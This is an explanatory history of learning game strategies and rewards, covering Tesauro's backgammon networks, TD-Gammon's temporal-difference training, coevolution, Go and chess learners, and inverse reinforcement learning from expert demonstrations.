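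Tesauro prevented both faults by constraining the network's connections and weights. One half of the network receives only board a and the other half only board b, and the two halves meet only at the output. Both halves use the same weights between the board and the hidden units (W₁ = W₂). The weights from the hidden units to the output are equal in size but opposite in sign (W₃ = −W₄). Each half thus reduces its board to a single number by the same calculation, and the output unit subtracts one number from the other.

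Let s(a) be the number that the left half produces for board a. The right half does the same calculation for board b but with the sign reversed, so it contributes −s(b). The output is then

output = g(s(a) − s(b))

where g is a function that rises from 0 to 1. Circles are impossible, because if s(a) is larger than s(b) and s(b) is larger than s(c), then s(a) must be larger than s(c). If the boards change places, the difference changes sign, and with a symmetrical S-shaped g an output of 0.8 becomes 0.2.

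The usual S-shaped curve in back-propagation networks was the logistic function. With that choice, and with no constant added at the output unit, the network computes

output = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(a) − s(b))) = e^s(a) / (e^s(a) + e^s(b))

which is the Bradley-Terry probability that a is better than b, with s as the score and e^s as the strength.

Tesauro required the output to invert exactly when the two boards change places, which rules out a constant term, or bias, at the output. A bias would act as a home advantage for whichever board was on the left, and the outputs for a pair in its two orders would no longer add up to 1.

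Tesauro cites neither Bradley nor Terry, and he presents the design as a way to get consistent rankings. He describes the training as standard back-propagation towards a target of 1 or 0 and does not say which measure of error he minimised. The equivalence therefore covers how the network turns scores into a prediction, but not necessarily how it arrives at the scores. The network's probabilities also mean something different from those in a taste test. A probability of 70% for two wines can mean that tasters disagree, or that one taster wavers. Tesauro supplied only one choice per position, so a 70% from his network reflects how well the features of the boards predicted his choices across many positions, not how often he would change his mind about this one.

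His method also treats the 19 comparisons from one position as separate evidence, although they all come from a single decision. Coulom later avoided this in Go by treating each decision as one contest among all the legal moves. Neither kind of record shows how the expert would rank the moves he rejected.

### What the comparisons achieved

For the 1988 experiments, Tesauro played 400 games against himself and recorded only his preferred move in each position. He left out racing positions, where the two sides had passed each other, and divided the rest into five categories, with a separate network for each. He set aside 200 positions per category for testing and had about 1,000 per category for training, or about 4,000 in the largest, which covered everything outside the endgame. The table shows how often each network's top choice matched his own, alongside results for networks of the older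 type trained on the same positions. Bearing in means bringing one's checkers home, and bearing off means removing them from the board at the end.

| Type of position | Trained on scores | Trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Bearing off | 82% | 83% |
| Bearing in | 54% | 60% |
| Opponent bearing off | 56% | 54% |
| Opponent bearing in | 60% | 66% |
| All others | 58% | 65% |

Tesauro considered the rise from 58% to 65% in the largest category a huge improvement, especially because the new network had only about 300 weights, compared with 8,000 in the old one. On 200 test positions, the rise amounts to 14 more matches, and a good part of that could be luck. But the networks trained on comparisons also won a larger share of actual games. They won 64% of 2,000 games against Gammontool, while those trained on scores had won 59% of 500. Against Tesauro himself, the winning rate rose from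 an estimated 35% over 100 games to about 42% over 400. The smaller networks clearly did no worse than the large ones, and probably did better.

It is harder to tell how much of this came from the comparisons, because Tesauro also changed the description of the board and no longer needed the random scores. He acknowledged that removing the random scores might explain some of the reduction in blunders.

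The drop in blunders struck Tesauro more than the percentages did. By his account, the older network made an atrocious blunder about once every two games, and an alarming share of these seemed random. He and Sejnowski were less harsh in their joint paper, where they wrote that the network's mistakes fell into clear categories with understandable causes. The new network blundered less often and less badly, and Tesauro could see why it made the mistakes that remained.

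He was surprised that hidden units brought no improvement, and he could not explain why. Without them, the score s(a) is a weighted sum of the 289 numbers that describe the board, the same form Samuel had used for checkers. But Samuel calculated each weight separately, so two features that measured nearly the same thing could both get a large weight, and that thing would count twice. Back-propagation adjusts all the weights together according to how well the weighted sum predicts the expert's choices, so one feature's weight can shrink if another feature already measures nearly the same thing.

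### Neurogammon at the Computer Olympiad

Tesauro's next program, Neurogammon, also learned from an expert's play. Tesauro later described its training data as a database of recorded expert games, and its input as the raw board plus a few hand-designed features. Its multilayer networks again used hidden units, which had not helped in 1988.

Neurogammon also handled the doubling cube, which lets a player offer to double the stakes. The opponent must then accept or concede the game. In 1988 Tesauro had hoped that a half-network's score for a single board would help with these decisions. But a player deciding whether to double needs to know how likely he is to win, and comparisons alone can't provide this because they determine the scores only up to an added constant. *Neurogammon Wins Computer Olympiad* (Tesauro, 1989) reports that the program used neural networks trained on expert data for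 both moves and doubling.

Neurogammon entered the First Computer Olympiad in London in 1989 and beat all five of its opponents. Game AI Forum's *1st Computer Olympiad, Backgammon* lists the runners-up, Video Gammon and Saitek Backgammon, with three wins each. Tesauro called Neurogammon the first learning program ever to win a tournament. Five results are a small sample in a game with dice, since a program with a 64% chance of winning each would win all five about one time in nine. The opposition was also modest by human standards. In 1995, Tesauro rated most commercial programs as weak intermediate players and Neurogammon as a strong intermediate one.

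### One expert as the teacher

Tesauro and Sejnowski recognized from the start that a network which learns only from a teacher "cannot surpass the teacher, except perhaps in thoroughness and endurance". In 1988 they were still well short of that limit. The network that won 42% of its games against Tesauro disagreed with him on about a third of ordinary positions, so it could still improve a lot by copying him more closely. TD-Gammon later overtook Neurogammon through self-play, which showed that a program could do better without copying anyone.

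Agreement with the teacher is also an imperfect measure of progress. If Tesauro picked an inferior move in a test position, a network got credit for copying him but not for finding the better move. When two moves were almost equally good, a network that picked the one he hadn't chosen was also counted as wrong. Games against other opponents avoid these problems, which is one reason to give the Gammontool results more weight than the rates of agreement.

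Training on several experts would even out individual quirks but not the mistakes they all share. Tesauro wrote in 1995 that backgammon experts had substantially changed how they judged positions over the previous 20 years, and had rejected many beliefs that nearly all of them once held. A network trained on the best players of 1975 would have learned those beliefs, no matter how many players were included.

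An expert's own games may also lack the positions where a learner most needs help. When Tesauro played both sides, he presumably seldom reached the bad positions that follow a beginner's blunder, but a network that blunders has to play on from them. The earlier training set partly addressed this by including 800 positions from games that the network itself had played. This took work from the expert, who had to find each mistake and supply the correction.

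None of these networks used the results of games in training. Tesauro and Sejnowski observed that their network had no information about the object of the game or about how a move leads to later consequences. The data therefore could not show whether a move Tesauro favoured tended to lose.

### Combining an expert's choices with temporal differences

In 1991 Utgoff and Clouse, at the University of Massachusetts, argued that a program should learn from both an expert's choices and the consequences of its own decisions, since there was no point in ignoring either. They described each state by a list of features, F, and valued it by a weighted sum of them, with weights W. If an expert prefers state C to state B, the weights should satisfy

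W · (F(C) − F(B)) > 0

and whenever they don't, the program adjusts them. Many different sets of values put the states in the right order, so Utgoff and Clouse expected this to be easier than learning the exact value of every state. They contrasted their method with Tesauro's, in which the network takes in both states. But a mirrored network without hidden units also computes a weighted difference between two lists of features, so the two methods are closer than the contrast suggests.

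They tested the idea on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The value of a state is the number of moves still needed, so lower is better and the inequality is reversed. The expert was a search program that always found the best move.

One learner used only temporal differences. Each time it examined a state, it moved its estimate for that state towards one more than the lowest estimate among the states that could follow. A second used only the expert's preferences. A third made both kinds of adjustment to the same weights, but asked the expert for a choice only when its last temporal-difference error was above 0.9. It therefore relied heavily on the expert at first and less as its predictions improved.

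| | 3 disks | 4 disks | 5 disks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to the expert: preferences only | 7 | 30 | 31 |
| Questions to the expert: both methods | 6 | 14 | 24 |
| Weight adjustments: preferences only | 5 | 9 | 11 |
| Weight adjustments: both methods | 35 | 131 | 409 |

The learner that used only temporal differences never solved the five-disk puzzle optimally. After training, it still examined 56 states on the way to a solution, while the other two learners examined 32, the minimum. The combined learner asked the expert fewer questions but made many more adjustments, which is worthwhile if the expert is a person and the adjustments take a computer almost no time. But it saved only seven questions out of 31 on the five-disk puzzle.

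Utgoff and Clouse also hoped that temporal differences would correct mistakes learned from a fallible human expert. They recognized that their own rule might prevent this, because a temporary rise in the learner's error would bring the expert back in. Their experiment could not test this, since its expert never made a mistake. They were still working on combining the two sources for the board game Othello, where their program had so far learned from each only separately.

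## TD-Gammon: learning backgammon without human judgement

Tesauro's next program, TD-Gammon, used temporal-difference learning to train on games against itself, without an expert. He developed it at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center, partly to compare this method with the training from an expert that he had used before.

Theory gave Tesauro little reason for optimism. *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (Tesauro, 1992) explained that mathematicians had proved the method settles on good predictions, but only for networks without hidden units and only for prediction. A learner that also picks the moves keeps changing the games it learns from, and it might get stuck in a poor style that happens to hold up against itself.

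### From the board to a move

In backgammon, two players each move 15 checkers in opposite directions along a track of 24 spaces, rolling dice to determine how far they can move. Landing on a lone opposing checker sends it back to the start. The first player to take all 15 checkers off the board wins. A win before the loser has taken off any checkers is called a gammon and counts double.

In the first full-game experiments, the network received 198 numbers describing the position. For each colour on each of the 24 spaces, four numbers indicated whether there were one, two, three or more than three checkers, making 192 in total. The other six covered checkers waiting to re-enter after a hit, checkers already off the board, and whose turn it was. None of the 198 indicated what makes a position good. They fed into as many as 40 hidden units, and four outputs estimated each colour's chances of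 a normal win and of a gammon (a double win). Tesauro left out the rare triple win.

The expected payoff to White is then

p₁ + 2p₂ − p₃ − 2p₄

If the four estimates are 0.45, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.10, White can expect to win 0.25 points on average. To choose a move, the program ran the position after each legal move through the network and picked the move with the best expected payoff for the side whose turn it was. The same network played both sides.

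Training began with random weights, so the first moves were random and games often lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves. Untrained networks won about 1% of their games against Gammontool, the commercial program Tesauro had already used as a benchmark.

### The TD(λ) update

After every move, the program adjusted the network with a rule called TD(λ), which Richard Sutton had published in 1988:

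wₜ₊₁ − wₜ = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σₖ λ^(t−k) ∇Yₖ, with k running from 1 to t

Here w stands for all the weights in the network, and Yₜ is the network's prediction at step t. Y is easiest to think of as White's chance of winning. With four outputs, the program does the calculation for each and adds up the weight changes.

The error, Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ, is the change in the prediction from one position to the next. The learning rate α is a small number that limits the size of each adjustment. The gradient ∇Yₖ measures how much a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the prediction for position k, which shows the direction to change each weight to raise that prediction. The number λ, between 0 and 1, determines how far back the correction extends to earlier positions.

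Suppose the prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The error is 0.1, and Tesauro's learning rate was also 0.1, so the gradients are multiplied by 0.01. He set λ to 0.7. The position that got the prediction of 0.5 therefore counts in full, the one before it counts 0.7, and the one before that 0.7², or 0.49:

change in weights = 0.01 × (∇Yₜ + 0.7 ∇Yₜ₋₁ + 0.49 ∇Yₜ₋₂ + …)

Suppose one weight has gradients of 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1 for these three positions, and earlier positions are ignored. The sum in brackets is 0.2 + 0.07 − 0.049 = 0.221, so the weight rises by 0.00221. This slightly raises the predictions for the two later positions and lowers the one for the earliest. But thousands of other weights change at the same time, and the combined changes will usually raise all three predictions.

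When the game ends, the actual result z replaces the next prediction, so the last error is z minus the final prediction. If Y is White's chance of winning, z is 1 when White has won and 0 when Black has. The last error is the only one calculated from anything other than the program's own predictions.

A very short game shows what λ does. Suppose the network predicts 0.5, then 0.6, then 0.4, and White wins. The three errors are 0.1, −0.2 and 0.6. All of them affect the first position, with weights of 1, λ and λ²:

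| λ | Total correction for the first position |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 − 0.14 + 0.294 = 0.254 |
| 1 | 0.1 − 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.5 |

With λ at 1, the intermediate predictions cancel out and the total is the gap between the first prediction and the result, while with λ at 0 only the next prediction counts. In experiments on a simplified endgame, Tesauro found that λ made almost no difference to how well the networks eventually played, although they trained faster with higher values.

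### Self-play against expert training

Tesauro first trained networks on the endgame and on races, then tried the whole game, mainly as a baseline for more sensible approaches. To his surprise, the networks learned within a few thousand games to hit opposing checkers, avoid leaving their own exposed and build blocks. The largest network had 40 hidden units and trained for 200,000 games. This took two weeks on an IBM workstation, whereas a person playing a game every ten minutes without a break would need almost four years.

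For comparison, Tesauro trained networks with the same inputs on more than 15,000 positions in which he had recorded his preferred move. The best of these won 59.4% of its games against Gammontool, and the best self-play network won 66.2%. When the two played each other 10,000 times, the self-play network won 55%, a margin too large to be luck over that many games. The self-play network also played evenly with Neurogammon, Tesauro's tournament winner, over another 10,000 games, even though Neurogammon had hand-designed features. Boyan (1992) independently confirmed Tesauro's results in a master's thesis.

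The tests against Gammontool made the self-play network look stronger than it was in one respect. Once the two sides had passed each other, Gammontool's own routine finished the game for both, because the expert-trained networks had never learned to race. The self-play network had learned to race, but it raced badly, and the tests didn't show this.

On 500 test positions, the expert-trained networks matched Tesauro's choices more often than the self-play networks did. The self-play networks played better, however, so ranking the networks by their agreement with the expert would have put the weaker ones first.

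Tesauro's explanation was that the expert-trained networks had picked up his style of blocking the opponent, which often led to complicated positions that he could handle but they couldn't. The self-play networks preferred to run and to fight for exposed checkers. They didn't play like an expert, but they had plenty of practice in the positions their style produced.

### Human knowledge in the inputs

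After a network given only the raw board position matched Neurogammon, Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-designed features, such as the strength of a blockade, to the input. When his 1992 paper went to press, a self-play network with these features was winning 71% of games against Gammontool and still improving. Every numbered version of TD-Gammon used these features. In *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play*, Tesauro (1994) rated the networks without them as strong intermediate players and the latest version with them as extremely close to the world's best.

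The features can't be the only cause of that difference, because the later versions also had more hidden units and far more training, and looked further ahead. But people had told the program that challenged the masters which features of a position to look at, though not whether those features were good or bad. They also supplied its doubling strategy. Training did not cover the doubling cube, so Tesauro fed the network's estimates into a formula from the 1970s.

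### Matches against the masters

Between 1991 and 1993, TD-Gammon played three series against some of the world's best players, including the former world champions Bill Robertie and Paul Magriel. The encyclopedia article *TD Gammon* lists a fourth series, from 1998, and gives the amount of training for each version.

| Version | Training games | Opponents | Games | Points | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
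| 1.0 (1991) | 300,000 | Robertie, Magriel, Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 (1992) | 800,000 | Top players at the World Cup | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 (1993) | 1.5 million | Robertie | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |
| 3.1 (1998) | over 6 million | Davis | 100 | −8 | −0.08 |

Version 1.0 evaluated only the positions after its own possible moves. Versions 2.0 and 2.1 also searched the opponent's replies for each possible dice roll, and version 3.1 searched one step further.

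The samples are too small to confirm the steady progress that the scores suggest up to 1993. Many games are worth more than one point because of gammons and doubling. If a typical game swings two points either way, luck alone will typically shift the total over 40 games by about 2 × √40, or 13 points. Robertie estimated that version 1.0 would lose 0.2 to 0.25 points a game against world-class players. Over 40 games that comes to 8 to 10 points, which is less than the typical effect of luck. So a one-point loss could have come from a program no better than version 1.0, or from one better than Robertie.

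The masters' opinions of the moves are more informative. Robertie thought version 2.1 was within a few hundredths of a point of the best players, and would be the favourite in a long session, where a human opponent would tire. Kit Woolsey, one of the top-rated players in the world, analysed dozens of its games. He thought it evaluated complex positions far better than he did, although he could still beat it in technical endgames where a person can calculate the answer.

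Woolsey's analysis relied partly on rollouts, in which a computer plays out each candidate move thousands of times with different dice and compares the average results, which removes most of the luck. According to *TD Gammon*, rollouts of the 1993 series showed that version 2.1 lost 0.163 points a game through poor choices of move, compared with 0.188 for Robertie. In the 1998 series, version 3.1 lost 0.050 points a game this way and Davis lost 0.183.

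A rollout assumes that the program playing out the games makes reasonable moves, so its mistakes could bias the result. Tesauro acknowledged this in 1995 but reported that experts had found rollouts reliable for most choices of move, even when the program was only an intermediate player. *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002) went further than any of the match results by claiming that TD-Gammon surpassed even the best human players when it looked a little way ahead. The paper also reported that at least two other programmers' neural networks seemed to have done the same.

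### A new opening

For some 30 years, nearly all experts used the 1 in an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 to move a checker onto an empty space in their home area. This move, called slotting, risks a hit in return for a strong position if the opponent misses. TD-Gammon rated a different move higher, using the 1 to split the two checkers at the far end of the board.

In 1992 Robertie published an article on the program in the magazine *Inside Backgammon*, with a rollout in which splitting did better than slotting. A few leading players tried splitting and had some success in tournaments, and others followed. By 1995, according to Tesauro, slotting had virtually disappeared from tournaments. The networks without hand-designed features had also rated splitting higher, so that result did not depend on expert knowledge in the inputs.

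Tesauro gave a more complicated example from the final of the 1988 World Cup. Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled a double 4 and made a move that three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon's move used two of the four steps differently, bringing the rear checkers forward to a place that experts considered inferior. In its rollout, this move was worth nearly a tenth of a point more than Sylvester's.

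Some of the evidence for TD-Gammon's choice not to slot came from games the program played out itself, so it was not independent. The tournament results came from people, but they were few and subject to luck. Experts still had good reason to change their minds about slotting, and a network trained on their earlier games would have learned to slot.

### Why it worked

The dice are part of the explanation, because they lead even a learner with fixed habits into a wide variety of positions. In a game without chance, two copies of the same program can keep repeating a narrow range of games and never reach the positions where their strategy is terrible. Researchers had already found such failures in checkers and Go. Dice also help to ensure that a backgammon game between random players ends, since pieces only move backwards when the opponent hits them. In another game, a random learner might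 move back and forth indefinitely and never receive a reward.

The dice also make the value of a position easier to learn. Moving one checker by one space usually changes a player's chance of winning only slightly, and neural networks are good at learning functions that change gradually. In chess, a position is won, drawn or lost under perfect play, and moving one pawn by one square can turn a win into a loss.

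More surprisingly, the networks chose good moves even though their predictions were poor. Their estimates of the chance of winning were typically off by about 10 percentage points, while the best move was often only 1 point or less better than the next. Tesauro used a made-up example to show how this is possible. Suppose move A wins with probability 0.846 and move B with 0.840. A network that estimates 0.719 for A and 0.621 for B is far off but still picks A, while one that estimates 0.842 for A and 0.843 for B is almost exactly right but picks B.

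All the candidate moves start from the same position, so they lead to similar boards. If the network overestimates one board, it probably overestimates the others by a similar amount, and the errors cancel when the program compares them, just as a constant added to every Bradley-Terry score does.

In Tesauro's endgame experiments, the prediction error kept falling during training, but the choice of moves usually peaked after some tens of thousands of games and then got worse. He suggested that this might be because the algorithm minimised prediction error, while a player cares about choosing good moves, or because the test positions differed from those in training.

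Finally, the networks could learn the game in stages. They first learned rules that a weighted sum can express, for example that exposed checkers are bad and blocks are good. These rules were already enough to beat a typical human beginner. The networks learned only later that the value of a block depends on where the other checkers are.

### A much simpler learner

Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair, of Brandeis University, doubted that temporal differences were the main reason for TD-Gammon's success. Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, described a learner that did not use them at all. It started from a network with 20 hidden units and all 3,980 weights at zero, which they called the champion. At each step they added random noise to the weights to create a challenger, and the two networks played a few games. If the challenger won clearly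 enough, the champion moved 5% of the way towards it:

new champion = 0.95 × champion + 0.05 × challenger

The first version replaced the champion outright and soon stopped improving, because a weaker challenger could win by luck and take over. Moving the champion only a small step toward the challenger reduced that risk. Pollack and Blair also had the networks play pairs of games with the same dice rolls and the sides swapped. At first a challenger had to win three games out of four, and later seven out of eight.

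After 100,000 rounds, the champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a public program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. When Pollack and Blair repeated the experiment ten times with the same settings, only one run produced a competitive player. They then waited until challengers were succeeding often enough before raising the number of games a challenger had to win, and all ten runs produced a competitive player. Their best players won about 45% of their games against Pubeval, which they considered roughly the level of Tesauro's 1992 networks.

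They concluded that much of the success came from self-play and from backgammon itself. Self-play gives the learner an opponent of the right strength at every stage. In their experiments, a learner that practised against a fixed opponent did worse, whether that opponent was weak or strong. Backgammon helps because the outcome usually stays open for a long time. They played out many positions from their champion's games and found that, as long as the two sides could still hit each other, the chance of winning typically stayed between about 15% and 85%, so almost every move could still affect the result. In other games, a learner that blunders early may already have lost, and then its later moves can't change its reward.

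Self-play can also fail when both sides benefit from not challenging each other. Two chess programs, for example, might settle for quick draws that expose neither side's weaknesses. Pollack and Blair called such outcomes "mediocre stable states". They argued that backgammon prevents them because it has no draws and the dice keep producing new positions.

Tesauro replied in the same issue of the journal. In *Comments on “Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy”* (1998), he called the method novel and surprising but rejected the comparison with his own results. He tested his 1992 networks against Pubeval, and they won 50.7% with 10 hidden units, 55.7% with 20 and 60.2% with 40. The fairest comparison was between his network with 20 hidden units and theirs, and he estimated the gap at 400 to 550 points on the rating scale used in human tournaments, about the difference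 between an average player and a world-class one.

He suspected that the network trained by the simpler method had learned only a weighted sum, despite its hidden units. Pubeval was a pair of weighted sums, one of them for races, so a network that made good use of its hidden units should have beaten it. When he repeated the experiment, his best player won 41% of its games against Pubeval. Its weights were still so small when it stopped improving that it behaved almost exactly like a weighted sum.

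Tesauro's measurements settle the question of playing strength, and they weaken the case against temporal differences as the main cause of his success. But his replication also supports part of Pollack and Blair's argument. Random changes and a handful of games were enough to get from no knowledge to a decent level of play, and the same method would have worked this well in few other games. Random changes are not necessarily limited to that level, since *GP-Gammon* (2005) reported that a program produced by a different evolutionary method won 58% of 1,000 games against Pubeval.

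Neither learner in the dispute needed human judgement for training. The simpler one also learned only from the results of its own games, and used them even more crudely.

### Go and chess

Like backgammon, Go has rules that reliably determine a winner, but it has no dice. In *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go*, Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski first copied Tesauro's approach on a small 9×9 board. To replace the variety that dice provide, they made the network choose its moves partly at random, favouring those it rated higher. The network needed 659,000 games to narrowly surpass Wally, a weak public program.

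They did much better once they built more knowledge of Go into the learner. Stones mostly stay where players put them, so the final board shows who controls each point. The new network predicted the fate of every point, which gave it 81 results to learn from in each game instead of one. It also used the same weights everywhere on the board, since a pattern of stones usually means much the same wherever it appears. This version narrowly beat Wally after only 3,000 games of self-play.

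Practice against other programs helped more than self-play. A network trained against Wally soon overtook the self-play network, but after about 2,000 games it became too specialised and got worse against The Many Faces of Go, a commercial program. After 1,000 more games, this time against Many Faces, it could reliably beat that program at a low playing level.

Thrun's *Learning To Play the Game of Chess* presented NeuroChess, a chess program that relied heavily on human expertise. Hans Berliner, an expert on computer chess, provided the features that described the board. One network learned from a database of 120,000 expert games how positions tend to develop, which helped another network learn which features mattered. In many training games, the program started with moves from a grandmaster game and then played against itself to the end. NeuroChess won about 13% of its games against GNU-Chess,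 a public program, when both searched equally far ahead. When GNU-Chess searched twice as far, NeuroChess won 11 games out of 2,400.

NeuroChess also moved its queen to the centre within the first few moves, which is usually a mistake. Thrun traced this to the grandmaster games. Grandmasters move the queen to the centre when it is safe there, so a central queen was correlated with winning in the database, and the program learned that it was good in itself. More self-play removed the fault but made training much longer. The rewards were correct in both cases. The fault arose because the grandmaster games included few of the bad positions that a careless queen move leads to.

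*Learning to Play Chess Using Temporal Differences* (Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, 2000) describes KnightCap, a chess program that learned by playing people and computers on the internet rather than itself. Because chess programs need to look many moves ahead, the researchers applied the temporal-difference update to the position at the end of the best line the search found, rather than to the position on the board. They also ignored most sudden improvements in the program's prospects, because these often came from opponents' blunders, which the program would have learned to expect.

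KnightCap started with standard values for the pieces and zero for everything else. In three days and 308 games, its rating rose from 1650, a decent club level, to 2150, which is master level. When it started with every piece valued the same as a pawn, it gained only about 300 points in more than 1,000 games. A copy that started with the standard piece values and trained for 600 games against itself scored 11% against the version trained online. Baxter and colleagues pointed out that self-play without dice produced many similar games, while outside opponents kept leading KnightCap into positions it evaluated wrongly. Players on the server also preferred opponents of similar strength, so KnightCap faced stronger players as it improved.

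In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered both chess and Go through self-play, using much larger networks and a search through many possible continuations.

### A correct and free reward

People helped these programs by designing features, setting the values of the pieces, supplying games to start from and playing against them. But nobody had to tell a program whether it had done well, because the rules determined the result at the end of every game.

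The reward from the rules is correct because winning is the actual goal. When TD-Gammon made moves that no expert would have made and won more often, it was playing better. A high score from a reward model doesn't guarantee better performance, because the score is only a substitute for the goal.

The reward also requires no human labour, which matters because the program must learn from many games. Tesauro estimated that a game's outcome carries one bit of information, or two with gammons, and that a network with several thousand weights therefore needs tens of thousands of games. Version 2.1 trained on 1.5 million. At ten seconds per game, a person would have needed more than 4,000 hours to judge the results, or about two years of full-time work.

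## Inferring a reward from demonstrations: inverse reinforcement learning, 2000-2008

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour of someone who performs a task well and infers a reward function that would explain it. It is useful when a reward is hard to write down. TD-Gammon took its reward from the rules of backgammon, but the rules of driving don't specify how much a minute saved is worth compared with a wider gap to the car in front. Most drivers couldn't put a number on it either, though they make such trade-offs all the time.

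Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), and two years later he and Andrew Ng formalised it in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Russell defined the task as determining which reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what it senses, and a model of its environment. Ramachandran and Amir repeat this definition in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). The agent could be an animal, such as a bee that weighs nectar against flying distance, or a human expert whose skill a robot should acquire.

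A robot could copy the expert's actions directly, as the backgammon networks did. The argument for inferring a reward instead is that it should still apply when circumstances change. For example, a record of one taxi trip is of little use in another city, but the driver's willingness to drive an extra minute to avoid a difficult left turn still applies there.

### Which rewards explain a policy

Ng and Russell began with the case where the observer knows the expert's whole policy and the environment has finitely many states. They write a1 for the expert's action in each state. The table P_a1 has one row per state, giving the probability of reaching each next state after that action. P_a is the same table for another action a, and R lists the unknown rewards, one per state.

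The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the expert goes next:

V = R + γ P_a1 V

Solving for V gives

V = (I − γ P_a1)⁻¹ R

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The policy is optimal if no other action leads to better states on average. The expert collects the current state's reward whichever action comes next, so that reward drops out of the comparison. What remains is that P_a1 V must be at least as large as P_a V in every state. Substituting the formula for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

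(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γ P_a1)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

This must hold in every state and for every other action a.

Suppose there are only two states. The observed action always leads to state 2 and the alternative always leads to state 1, so every row of P_a1 is (0, 1) and every row of P_a is (1, 0). The condition then requires V₂ − V₁ to be non-negative. Under the expert's policy, V₁ = R₁ + γV₂ and V₂ = R₂ + γV₂. Subtracting one from the other leaves

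V₂ − V₁ = R₂ − R₁

so the expert's behaviour is optimal whenever R₂ ≥ R₁. Rewards of 0 and 1 satisfy this, and so do 0 and 100, or −5 and −4. So do 0 and 0, since every policy is optimal when there is nothing to gain.

### Choosing one reward among many

Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and dealt with it by adding preferences for what counts as a good explanation. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) describes two of them. The reward should make the expert's action better than the next-best action by as wide a margin as possible, and it should be small, ideally zero in most states. Because the condition is linear in R, the best reward can be found quickly with a linear program, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. The program must also limit the size of each reward, since otherwise it could widen the margin forever by scaling up all the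 rewards.

In the two-state example, with rewards limited to between −1 and 1, the linear program maximises

2(R₂ − R₁) − λ(|R₁| + |R₂|)

where the first term adds up the margins in the two states and λ sets the penalty for large rewards. If λ is below 2, the answer is R₁ = −1 and R₂ = 1. If λ is above 2, the penalty outweighs the margin and the answer is zero for both, which is the empty explanation that the method was meant to avoid. Nothing in the expert's behaviour indicates that state 1 is unpleasant rather than neutral. The −1 comes entirely from the preference for a wide margin.

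A second algorithm handled environments with too many states to list by treating the reward as a weighted sum of features. A third used recorded trajectories instead of the expert's full policy. It started with an initial reward, trained a policy on it, and then searched for a new reward under which the expert did better than every policy trained so far.

Ng and Russell tested their algorithms on small simulated problems where they already knew the true reward and could check the answer. One was a 5-by-5 grid, which Shaz-5 later rebuilt in code in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*. The agent starts in the lower-left corner and heads for the upper-right, but moves in a random direction 30% of the time. Only one state has a reward, and plots reproduced in The Gradient show the estimated reward becoming simpler as the penalty increased. Another problem was the mountain-car task, in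 which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the original algorithm for recorded trajectories as not very practical or efficient, but an important first step.

### Matching an expert without finding the reward

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to perform as well as an expert without identifying the expert's true reward. They assumed that this reward is a sum of known features of the state, such as a car's lane and whether it has just hit something, weighted by unknown weights w.

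For any policy π, one can add up how much of each feature it accumulates over time, with later steps discounted as usual:

μ(π) = expected value of φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …

Here φ(s) is the list of features of state s, and Abbeel and Ng called μ(π) the policy's feature expectations. The policy's total expected reward is w · μ(π). If a learner's discounted time in each lane and discounted number of collisions match the expert's, it earns the same reward whatever the weights are. If its feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's, its reward is within ε too, provided the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1.

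The algorithm starts with a random policy. It finds the weights that score the expert above every policy so far by the widest margin, trains a new policy with those weights as the reward, and adds it to the list. It stops when no weights give the expert a margin larger than ε. A designer can then try the policies and pick one, or the program can mix them by choosing one at random at the start of each run, so that the averages match the expert's.

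Abbeel and Ng proved that the algorithm stops after a limited number of rounds, and that a limited number of demonstrations is enough. To succeed with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

demonstrations, where k is the number of features. The number of states does not appear in the formula. With 64 features, a discount factor of 0.99, a tolerated loss of a tenth of the maximum reward and a 5% chance of failure, it gives about 100,000 demonstrations.

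In practice, the learner needed far fewer demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng tested it on a 128-by-128 grid divided into 64 regions, about a tenth of which had a reward. It came close to the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations. A program that repeated the expert's action in familiar states and moved at random elsewhere needed many more, because it learned nothing about squares the expert had not visited. Two other programs, which learned one rule of action for each region, never matched the expert. One weight per region was enough to describe the goal, but sensible behaviour also depends on where the agent is within a region.

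Their better-known experiment used a driving simulator. The car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, and could drive in any of three lanes or off the road on either side. One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately dangerous. For each style, the algorithm ran for 30 rounds and the researchers chose a policy by inspection. The table shows the share of time the car spent in collisions and the weight given to collisions in the reward that produced the chosen policy.

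| Style | Demonstrator | Learner | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.106 |
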